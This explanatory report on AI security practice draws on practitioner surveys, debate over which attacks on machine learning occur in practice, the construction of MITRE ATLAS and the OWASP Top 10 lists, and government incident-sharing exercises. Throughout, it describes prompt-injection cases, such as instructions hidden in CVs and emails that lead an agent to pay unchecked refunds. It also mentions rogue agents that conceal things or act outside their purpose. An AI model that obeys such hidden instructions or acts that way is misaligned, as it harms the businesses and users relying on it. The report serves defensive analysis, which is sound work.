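Participants were least likely to have dedicated controls for the software that connects an agent's model to its tools, the credentials the agent acts with, and the text that passes through it, including prompts, retrieved documents and memory. When asked what worried them most, they most often named the text and the credentials. Prompt injection arrives through this text, yet only about one in nine participants in the O'Reilly survey worried about it. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference,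 since a professional can worry about untrusted text in an agent's memory without calling the danger "prompt injection". People who complete a survey on AI security decisions may also know more about the subject than those who answer a general one. Zeltser's article, too, has something to promote, as it recommends a framework and a catalogue of tools for filling the gaps it reports.

Half of 300 US security leaders surveyed by the security company Pentera named a lack of internal expertise as an obstacle to securing AI, according to *AI is Everywhere, But CISOs are Still Securing It with Yesterday's Skills* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by a Pentera employee. Managers' opinions are even less direct evidence of what staff know than the staff's own self-assessments.

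None of these industry surveys tested what security engineers know. Researchers could start with Bieringer and colleagues' method by giving an engineer the design of an agent, asking where an attacker could strike, and only afterwards naming the attacks the engineer missed. They could then ask how the engineer would stop each attack, which would show whether an engineer who recognises the term "prompt injection" also expects a filter or a patch to end the problem. With 100 engineers chosen at random, they could estimate the share who overlook a given attack to within about ten percentage points.

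## Why the gap persists inside organisations

Even an engineer who found every attack in such a test would need authority over her company's AI systems, time to examine them, and colleagues who tell her what they are building. Recent surveys of managers and older interviews with practitioners suggest that many engineers lack at least one of these. Other researchers have asked whether neglecting AI security was a mistake, since attackers often had easier options.

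### Who is responsible

The consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries about security, including who was accountable for AI risks. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reports that 29% named the technology function or its head, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the security function, so more than a quarter must have given some other answer.

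These figures show that companies assign the job to different teams, not that any one company has left it unassigned. But the security function came last of the three, and its staff are the ones who know how to write a threat model.

In the same survey, 52% called adversarial AI attacks their biggest gap in preparedness. The term can mean attacks on AI systems or attacks carried out with AI. Muncaster takes it to mean attacks on AI systems, but if some respondents understood it the other way, fewer than 52% were thinking of their own models.

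The best evidence of what happens inside a company comes from an older study, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 21 people who built models or prepared data for them. Only one reported a dedicated team to deal with attacks on machine learning. When asked who should put defences in place, other interviewees suggested a security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company.

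Some organisations relied on their suppliers for security. One respondent told Siva Kumar and colleagues in 2020 that the company rented its machine learning and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Even if a supplier makes its model harder to fool, the customer still has to decide which files its agent may open. Only six of the 28 organisations in the study were ready to assign staff to machine learning security, and all six were large companies or government bodies.

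Divided responsibility is a particular problem with poisoning, because a doctored CV enters when one team collects the data but does damage after another team deploys the model. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they did not know how their data had been gathered or protected, and an engineer who collected data knew little about the models others would build from it. Several participants treated the data as safe because it was internal. Each team can do its job properly without anyone checking for poisoned data. Security staff might have noticed this, but one manager of data scientists in banking had never worked on a project with them.

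### Expertise, tools and money

Half of the security leaders in Pentera's survey reported a lack of expertise, the obstacle they named most often. According to The Hacker News, 48% knew too little about how their organisation used AI, and 36% lacked tools designed for AI systems. Three-quarters relied on existing security controls to protect AI, and 11% had tools made specifically for it.

Pentera sells security testing, and its employee's article concludes that organisations need more expertise and better ways to check their controls. The 75% figure is also less alarming than it sounds, for the reason given earlier about the lamp shop's refund limit. More seriously, 67% of respondents had only a limited view of where their organisation used AI, and none claimed a full view. The lamp-shop review began with an inventory because engineers can't review agents they don't know about.

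Only 17% of Pentera's respondents named budget as a main concern, and 84% of the security and finance leaders in PwC's results expected their budgets to grow. But a lack of money may partly explain the lack of expertise. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, who worked on defence projects, thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. A security leader may be able to afford software but not those specialists. A larger security budget also doesn't help a data scientist with a tight deadline, and several participants said their projects left no time for defences.

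### A job that never asks for it

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security in their advertisement. Their participants were therefore less likely to have a special interest in security than those who answered Boenisch and colleagues' questionnaire, which announced its topic. Nearly half of the Upwork participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. People who take freelance work may have weaker ties to a company's security staff than other employees do, so the isolation the researchers found may be worse than usual. The study also predates the wide use of AI agents.

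Participants mostly learned what a project, certificate or degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. The one exception worked in the defence sector, where even clients seldom asked about such attacks. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered the subject at university, but none could describe a specific defence against these attacks. At the time, the researchers knew of no course on the subject on the large online teaching platforms Coursera and Udemy. The remaining sources were research papers, which one participant thought about one in ten practitioners could read, and podcasts, which explained attacks but tended to leave out the remedies.

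Some participants wrongly believed they were already protected. One company's data engineer thought evasion would require breaking into the company's servers, even though it offered its models through a public interface. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Bieringer and colleagues, nine of 15 participants believed something they already did worked as a defence. Some may have been right, but few had checked.

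Workplace incentives favoured accuracy. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants tested their models thoroughly for mistakes, but only one tested a model against attackers, and none monitored a deployed model for attacks. Defences such as adversarial training can reduce accuracy. One participant said a bank would not accept that, because less accurate predictions lose money, and that the security staff would have to adapt. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat was serious enough.

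These causes can reinforce one another. If nobody monitors a model, attacks on it go unrecorded, and the company can't tell whether it is being attacked. Managers and clients then have no incident to worry about, so they don't ask for defences, and practitioners have no reason to learn about them.

### The case for low concern

Perhaps practitioners neglected these attacks because they had more urgent ones to handle. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that academic papers had concentrated on attacks that criminals had little reason to use. They reason that an attacker chooses the cheapest method that works, and that a defender should spend money on the most likely attacks.

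Suppose a successful attack would cost a company L, and a defence lowers the yearly chance of one from p₀ to p₁. The defence is worth buying only if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where C is its yearly cost, including any loss of accuracy. If the defence stops gradient-based evasion but attackers can blur a logo instead, they will switch methods, and p₁ will be almost as high as p₀. The defence then achieves very little, even if it works perfectly against the attack its inventors had in mind.

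Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, not computing an evasive input. He also asked why he should prioritise this attack when many other, more common attacks already got past detectors.

Facebook's spam defences show that a single model may be only a small part of a system. Each post goes through four layers of checks: first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, and finally for the content itself. Academic papers usually attack a model like those in the fourth layer, but anyone who sends thousands of trial images to estimate a gradient is likely to set off the first. A blocked attacker typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get a different response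 to the same post next time. This description comes from a paper co-written by someone who worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so it is first-hand but comes from the company itself.

Academic researchers often measure an attack's effort by the number of queries it needs, which can also mislead. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, and four teams managed all ten. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but submitted their last entry on day 42. Another entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. The winners spent some of their time waiting to see how others did, so the dates don't show exactly how long they worked. Even so, a criminal would probably prefer the second result because it came 30 days sooner.

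Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. A fifth included experiments on a real machine-learning system. Only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none of those figures included people's time.

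Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than research papers had claimed. Some of those papers had claimed more than 95% success with fewer than 1,000 queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, researchers had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have given a realistic attacker what they wanted.

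Practitioners had also heard exaggerated warnings. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

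### What the case leaves out

The phishing study described earlier, also by Apruzzese and colleagues, is the most direct evidence that criminals use simple tricks, but its design could have missed better ones. On the 100 evasive pages, from July 2022, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping an image (20). Some pages combined several tricks. But analysts received only the pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so they would not have seen a page that an attacker had computed and the detector had confidently accepted.

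Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that a page does not reliably show whether its maker used a gradient or guessed, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the maker. In the slides for a February 2023 talk, they asked "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Low numbers of reported incidents are also weak evidence that attacks are rare if few people are looking for them. Mink and colleagues suggest that reports undercount attacks on models because these are hard to detect, and they found nobody who monitored for them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that public reports cover only a fraction of real attacks on the most valuable targets, and that government agencies and large companies see methods unknown to most researchers. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and an argument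 from unseen attacks could justify almost any amount of spending.

Even if "real attackers don't compute gradients", they may still search for changes that fool a detector, so a defence against gradient-based attacks may also protect against them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever one fools the detector best, and repeats. This is fuzzing, an old technique for finding bugs in ordinary software, and it resembles a gradient-based attack except that the changes are random. The paper assumes that criminals would work this way but does not show that they have.

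Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers were studying the wrong methods, not that models are safe or that companies could ignore the problem. They say that criminals try to evade phishing detectors and sometimes succeed.

### Attacks in practice by 2026

Since then, language models have made possible an easier attack than any in the 88 papers. A job applicant can hide an instruction to the model in a CV without knowing any machine learning. Agents have made this attack more attractive because they can act on what they read.

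Gradient-based attacks have not become common in the same way, at least in network intrusion detection, where researchers have looked hardest for practical ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still calls them impractical there. An outsider can't see the detection model's weights and usually can't query it. The measurements the model uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one without affecting others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier assessments overlooked models that change over time. An attack prepared against one version of a model may fail on a later version.

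| Attack | Use by real attackers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Images and web pages altered by hand | Routine | Phishing pages in 2022, and more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me in 2020 |
| Hidden instructions in CVs | Routine | About 1% of CVs in the study that Loukides cites |
| Prompt injection through agents' tools | Growing | The surge in 2025 that Huang and colleagues describe |
| Poisoning | Occasional | Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal |
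| Model extraction and membership inference | Unclear | None of the five attacks that practitioners described to Grosse and colleagues, but the queries can look ordinary |
| Evasion with gradients | Rare, if it happens at all | No confirmed case against network intrusion detection |

The record so far supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers choose low-effort methods, and prompt injection takes very little effort. But the record doesn't support continued low concern at a company whose agent reads text from strangers. In 2022, a team whose model saw only internal data had good reason to put phishing and stolen passwords first. That reasoning no longer applies if the team has since connected a language model to its email.

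### What experts would do first

In an agenda published in July 2026 by the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND, Gekker and colleagues rank projects that could improve AI security. The three they consider most important are a US policy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, better sharing of information about threats and incidents, and rules for what agents may do in the outside world. Such rules resemble the limits on the lamp shop's refund tool, on a larger scale.

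To produce the ranking, the researchers first drew up 60 possible projects from five interviews. Fourteen experts, half from industry and the rest from government and civil society, then met at a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the description the experts had been given for each rating. A project that ten experts all rate 4 therefore scores 10, but it scores 37 if three of them rate it 5 instead.

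The exact order of the projects could easily change. The top three scored 46.89, 46.75 and 46.00. With 14 experts, one expert raising a rating from 4 to 5 would add about 6.4 points, enough to lift the sixth-place project to fourth. The experts also disagreed more than usual about the top-ranked deterrence policy. The list gives a rough group of favoured projects, but the positions within it mean little.

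A second ranking measures cost-effectiveness. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts to do the same thing. If I is average importance, E average effort and N the number of existing efforts, the score is

I / (E × (N + 1))

A free online collection of AI security tools, guidance and training materials ranked first. Its importance score was only 8.75, the lowest of the 20 projects whose full scores the agenda lists, but it ranked first because its E × (N + 1) was about 3.8, compared with about 260 for the deterrence policy. The published top ten also leaves out methods for auditing AI companies, which had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, although they are listed among the ten most important projects.

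Irregular sells testing and assessment services, and its researchers helped design the ranking. The agenda discloses this and says that independent reviewers checked whether the method favoured the company. Specifications for expert red teaming, which would suit Irregular's business, came second in the published cost-effectiveness list. The experts disagreed unusually widely in their ratings of that project's importance.

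None of the agenda's 18 final priority areas is mainly about hiring or training security staff. Staff come up as a possible threat, in a proposal for government background checks on people with access to sensitive AI systems. The researchers added this proposal only after merging three similar projects, which left a place on the list. Training is part of the online collection, which would add practical exercises later if enough people used the site and volunteered to maintain it.

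This omission doesn't contradict the security leaders who told Pentera that they lacked expertise. The agenda mainly covers the most capable AI systems and the governments that might try to steal them, whereas Pentera asked about the AI that companies already use. For those companies, the most relevant proposal may be a small part of the online collection, a "Start here" section for developers who build with AI but are not security experts.

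## How working groups write shared catalogues and guidance

Developers who build with AI but have no security training can choose from plenty of free guidance. Much of it is written by working groups whose members come from security companies, banks, universities and government agencies. Many of the groups' publications refer to two others: MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, and the "Top 10" lists of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation.

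### From an incident to a shared name

Most groups follow a similar routine. Members bring cases, agree on names for what happened, draft entries, collect comments, publish the result and later revise it. Toolmakers, teachers and auditors then adopt the names. Every step loses some information about the original case, as it would with the lamp shop's weekend of improper refunds.

The shop would probably withhold its customers' emails because they contain personal data, so the group would have to work from a summary. The group would hear nothing from shops that suffered the same attack and never noticed. Members would also have to decide what to call the attack. The attackers hid text in emails, which makes it indirect prompt injection, but the agent could also pay refunds that nobody checked, which OWASP calls excessive agency. Both names are correct, though the first draws attention to the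 emails and the second to the refund tool.

The drafters would cut details that applied only to lamps, and might also cut the daily refund limit that kept the loss to £960. Reviewers might ask to restore the limit if they had time to read the drafts, which is more likely if their employers pay for that time. After publication, the wording stays the same until the next edition, even if attackers change their methods. When an auditor asks a different shop whether it has "addressed prompt injection", the owner truthfully answers that it has bought a filter, but still hasn't learned to limit refunds.

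Groups accept these losses because people have trouble discussing a problem without a common name for it. According to *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment of the catalogue by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to box-ticking. Teams can also turn a shared vocabulary into a checklist, as the auditor's question shows.

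### How MITRE ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do on ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) bases ATT&CK on real-world observations and presents it as a common language for defenders. In 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and other partners applied the same format to machine learning in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which grew into ATLAS.

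ATLAS arranges attacks in a table. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at one stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, and some techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques. One sub-technique, AML.T0008.003, covers physical objects that an attacker prepares to confuse a model or its sensors, such as patterned stickers, T-shirts and laser pointers. A case study retells one attack as a series of techniques. MISP, a tool for sharing threat information, holds a copy of the table's entries.

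MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, shows how incidents enter the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how analysts matched the behaviour in several incidents to ATLAS's tactics and techniques and drew the steps in order. They then identified the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on. Blocking a chokepoint may stop several attacks that begin differently.

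By the October 2021 release of ATLAS, MITRE (2021) had imported 14 of its 16 tactics and several of its techniques from ATT&CK, along with the layout. A security engineer who knows ATT&CK can therefore follow much of an ATLAS case without knowing how models work. In the CurXecute flaw described earlier, only the hidden instructions would be new to this engineer, who could record them in the same sequence as the commands and credential theft that followed.

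The familiar format can also lead engineers to expect that prompt injection, listed in the same table as ordinary intrusion techniques, has the same kind of remedy. David C warned about this mistake in comparisons with SQL injection.

The catalogue has grown quickly. The counts below come from MITRE's October 2021 release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI that cites MITRE's changelog.

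| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The number of tactics hardly changed in four years, while the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques nearly tripled, from 47 to 140. Contributors added 28 of these in two months of autumn 2025. The increase reflects what contributors wrote; attackers' behaviour may not have changed as quickly. MITRE developed the new agent techniques in the September release with Zenity, which sells security for agents. Zenity knows the subject well but also benefits when others worry about it.

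Much of the recent material came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for their contributions. Five are banks, and others include Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon Business and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, but none is a business like the lamp shop. Together they helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. Outsiders can also submit case studies, and the September 2025 release included one from a user, but they first have to notice an attack and know that ATLAS exists.

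A technique that a researcher managed once can look as serious in the table as one that criminals use every day. A review described in the previous section found that some of ATLAS's supposed real-world cases were researchers' own tests. In September 2025 MITRE added a "maturity" label that shows how much evidence there is for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means it has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the table by this label, which makes it harder to mistake every listed technique for a present danger.

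MITRE also now updates ATLAS every month. New attacks get into the catalogue sooner, but anyone who has copied it into a tool or a course has to update their copy more often. ATLAS can fall out of date in the same way, because it imported some of its tactics from ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that in April 2026 ATT&CK split one of those tactics, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The two catalogues will no longer match on this tactic unless MITRE makes the same change in ATLAS.

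### OWASP's list for language-model applications

ATLAS does not rank its techniques by importance, so a developer with little time may not know where to start. OWASP writes its lists for such developers. The foundation already had a well-known Top 10 for web applications when Steve Wilson, a software executive, began looking into the security of language models in spring 2023. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter from his O'Reilly book, Wilson recalls summarising research papers with ChatGPT, showing it part of the web list and asking for a draft in the same form. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders.

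A much larger group then took over. OWASP puts it at nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. They spent a month proposing risks, wrote up 43, and voted in several rounds to cut the list to ten. They may have folded some of the other 33 into those ten. Small teams then worked on each entry and put it out for public review.

Model extraction, for example, no longer has its own category in the OWASP list, so a reader who looks only at the ten headings won't find it. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped "model theft" as a category. The 2026 edition still includes the attack under "unbounded consumption", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes as letting users run a model without limits. Users can then overload the service, run up its costs or copy the model.

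The 2026 edition, published in August, kept the ten categories of 2025 but moved eight of them.

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
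| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Some entries also changed in scope. The security company Invicti, whose *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the document at length, reports that prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video. Hidden context exposure covers tool descriptions and retrieved company policies as well as the system prompt, and OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can read all of it. Improper output handling fell to last place even though its entry grew, so a lower rank does not mean that the danger has shrunk.

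OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the reordering changed some of the numbers. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026, so a test report that cites it without a year could refer to either.

### The vote and the incident record

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail for classifiers to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one year of imperfect data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

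A simplified version shows what these weights do. Let v be a risk's place in the vote and d its place in the incident record, and rank the risks by

0.75v + 0.25d

with the lowest score first. A risk that came ninth in the vote and first in the record would score 7. Something like this happened to misinformation, which was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the record, and which rose from ninth place to seventh.

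Prompt injection does not fit this formula. It came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one risk for which the vote and the incident record fully matched. If that risk came second in both, it would score 2 and rank first. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as vote shares, or used its judgement at the end.

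OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be true, but the count could also be low for other reasons. Prompt injection often has no faulty product version for a vulnerability database to list. A classifier may also label an injection that leaked customer records as disclosure. Or attackers may use the method less than practitioners fear. If good defences can explain a low count, almost no evidence could count against ranking prompt injection first, since a high count would also have justified that rank. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing incident rates in systems with strong and weak defences.

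The other large disagreement, over misinformation, may come partly from the choice of data. A database of AI harms is likely to include wrong answers that no attacker caused, which would raise misinformation's rank in the record. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, suggests the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the record measures what has caused harm. He also thinks misinformation has become more dangerous because software now acts on a model's wrong answers.

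The main advice in the 2026 edition is to assume that somebody will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks". The lamp shop's daily limit is one such safeguard. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, something careful developers could largely avoid. People who learned the subject then and have not returned to it may still believe that careful development is enough to prevent most prompt injection.

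Larry Maccherone, a software founder, accepts the advice in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it never behaves quite the same way twice, and that it would be safer to detect failures quickly and let the agent repair them. He would give agents more freedom to do this. His approach suits mistakes that an agent can undo, but it would not have helped the lamp shop with refunds it had already paid.

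### The list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents. The first list treats a model as a component of an application, while the new one treats it as an actor with tools and memory. A public draft received thousands of comments. A board of outside experts also reviewed the list, including Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) credits hundreds of contributors, while OWASP's press release (2025) mentions input from over 100 people.

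| Entry | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT code execution flaw |
| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | None |
| Cascading failures | None |
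| Human-agent trust exploitation | None |
| Rogue agents | Replit "meltdown" |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name incidents for only six of the ten risks in their launch article, though they insist that the risks are not theoretical. Some of these incidents are flaws that researchers could have demonstrated without any criminal using them. The final entry on the list includes agents that conceal things or act on their own, so it covers failures with no attacker.

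Many of the people who praised the new list in OWASP's press release work for companies that sell protection for agents, and one of them also recommended his company's product there. OWASP also takes money from sponsors through a programme it began with the 2025 edition of the language-model list. None of this shows that a sponsor influenced a ranking. The higher ranking of excessive agency in 2026 suits those companies, but OWASP reports that the incident record also supported it.

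### What other groups add

The OWASP AI Exchange, which is separate from the project behind the Top 10 lists, tries to connect guidance that others have written. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act, so the volunteers' work could be used in regulation. The Coalition for Secure AI brings together technology companies, including some that build or host the models their customers use. Unlike outside groups that publish catalogues, those companies can change a default setting for every customer at once.

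National cyber agencies can recommend using fewer AI agents more easily than a group whose sponsors sell products for agents can. For example, the lamp shop's engineer consulted joint guidance from six agencies that recommends agents only for low-risk tasks.

A standard can also turn advice into something an assessor can check. John Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI. The guide is now part of a baseline standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation, according to Sotiropoulos (2026). A buyer can name that standard in a contract and ask the supplier for evidence of compliance. The OWASP list is less suited to this because it imposes no rules and offers no certification, as an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools notes.

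Sotiropoulos also chairs OWASP's agent list. Vassilev worked on both the NIST taxonomy and the review of that list, and Zenity's technology chief sat on the same review board while his company contributed to ATLAS. Experts who move between groups help keep the terms consistent. But agreement between several documents may not be independent confirmation, since the same few people may have written or reviewed them all.

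### Too many documents

An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list of language-model risks matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks. According to Invicti, three of these frameworks come from MITRE, three from OWASP itself, two from NIST and one from the Cloud Security Alliance. OWASP has since added a standard for controlling agents, which another group donated, and a further guide to how the frameworks fit together.

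A company might reasonably use ATLAS, the Top 10 and the ETSI standard together, because ATLAS describes attacks, the Top 10 ranks risks and the ETSI standard sets requirements. Having many documents becomes a problem when they use different words for the same thing or give different advice. On the day OWASP launched its agent list, the launch article called the first entry "agent goal hijack" while the press release called it "agent behavior hijacking". The lamp shop could also read the six agencies' guidance as advice not to automate refunds, and OWASP's as advice to automate them within limits.

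Representatives of several groups met on 21 April 2026 and formed MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. The announcement, carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), lists seven founding participants:

- OWASP
- NIST
- the SANS Institute, a security training company
- the Cloud Security Alliance
- the Center for Internet Security
- the Coalition for Secure AI
- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning

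MOSAIC began without MITRE and ETSI, the organisations behind ATLAS and the European standard. Its founders plan to share their work plans, agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk", and coordinate through GitHub. They say they don't want to write another framework. Any mature AI security initiative may join.

The evidence for the harm they want to prevent is weak. Rob T. Lee of SANS said that students get different answers when they ask which framework to follow, and that defenders have complained for two years that conflicting guidance slows them down. He is well placed to hear such complaints. The announcement also says that 60% of organisations lack the skills to defend against current threats, and that 27% report breaches linked to such gaps. Neither figure measures confusion about AI guidance, and SANS sells training to fill skills gaps.

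At its launch, MOSAIC had an agreement to cooperate and a list of next steps without dates. Its most concrete product was a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls from different standards. A test version was already online, but the AI Exchange had introduced it on OpenCRE, an existing open-source platform. Such links save readers from searching each document separately, but linked entries may still differ in meaning. For example, a link from OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption to an ATLAS entry on model extraction would fit only part of the OWASP entry.

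Agreeing on definitions will probably take longer. OWASP's security lists already include misinformation and rogue agents, which many people would call safety problems. The presidential order of September 2026 also requires NIST to write "super intelligence" where the other founders write "artificial intelligence".

### Who uses the guidance

OWASP (2026) reports that people downloaded the new language-model list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and that the project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures show interest, but not how many people read the list, since one person can download it twice and another can join the LinkedIn group without reading the list. In Kakkad and colleagues' small survey, LinkedIn was one of the most popular ways to keep up with threats, so some members may well learn from the posts. OWASP's announcement doesn't report what readers did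 afterwards, and Cunningham and Dotter likewise count what contributors added to ATLAS but not what defenders changed as a result.

Other institutions have adopted the names. The US health department cited version 0.5 of the first OWASP list, an early draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Microsoft researchers Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) cite both OWASP lists and ATLAS as background in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. They point out that an agent may do something outside its purpose even though every action is permitted and nothing resembles an attack, a danger that attack catalogues can miss.

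Sotiropoulos and colleagues give one example of OWASP's work being used, not just cited. They report that GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, built a naming service for agents from an OWASP proposal and put it into production. This is a change in practice, but the account is OWASP's own, and they don't say whether the service has prevented any attacks.

Engineers who aren't on a committee may learn about the lists only through security companies' articles, which introduce errors. Invicti says excessive agency made the biggest climb of 2026, but it rose three places while unbounded consumption rose four. ReversingLabs presents a comment by Patel as a point about embedding weaknesses, but the quoted words are about output handling.

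Security engineers may learn more from a catalogue they already use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques. An engineer who has never opened ATLAS will come across these during ordinary work. ML practitioners are less likely to, because few have reason to consult ATT&CK.

A working group could measure its effect fairly cheaply by adapting the test suggested earlier, in which engineers look for weak points in an agent's design. It could recruit people who have never helped write guidance, give the list to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves' answers. If the people with the list mentioned prompt injection more often but still relied on a filter to stop it, they would have learned OWASP's term but not its main advice.

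## How governments and companies share incidents and rehearse responses

A catalogue entry may help an engineer who reviews an agent next month, but a company that the same attackers will reach tomorrow needs a warning sooner. The first victim therefore has to tell somebody what happened while it is still working out the details. In the Irregular and RAND agenda, experts ranked better sharing of this kind among their three most important projects. Such sharing is mostly voluntary in the United States, where JCDC.AI is the main attempt to organise it for attacks on AI systems.

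The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and private companies plan for attacks together through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). CISA wanted the collaborative's AI branch, JCDC.AI, to bring together companies that supply AI, companies that sell security for it, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

### Two rehearsals in 2024

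In a tabletop exercise, organisers describe an invented incident step by step, and participants say what they would do at each point. Nobody attacks a real computer, but the discussion can reveal that a model's supplier and its customer each expect the other to call the authorities.

JCDC.AI held its first exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI system, working out what each organisation would share and with whom. CISA named 13 of the participating companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and four that sell protection for AI systems (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence). The FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of defence and justice also took part.

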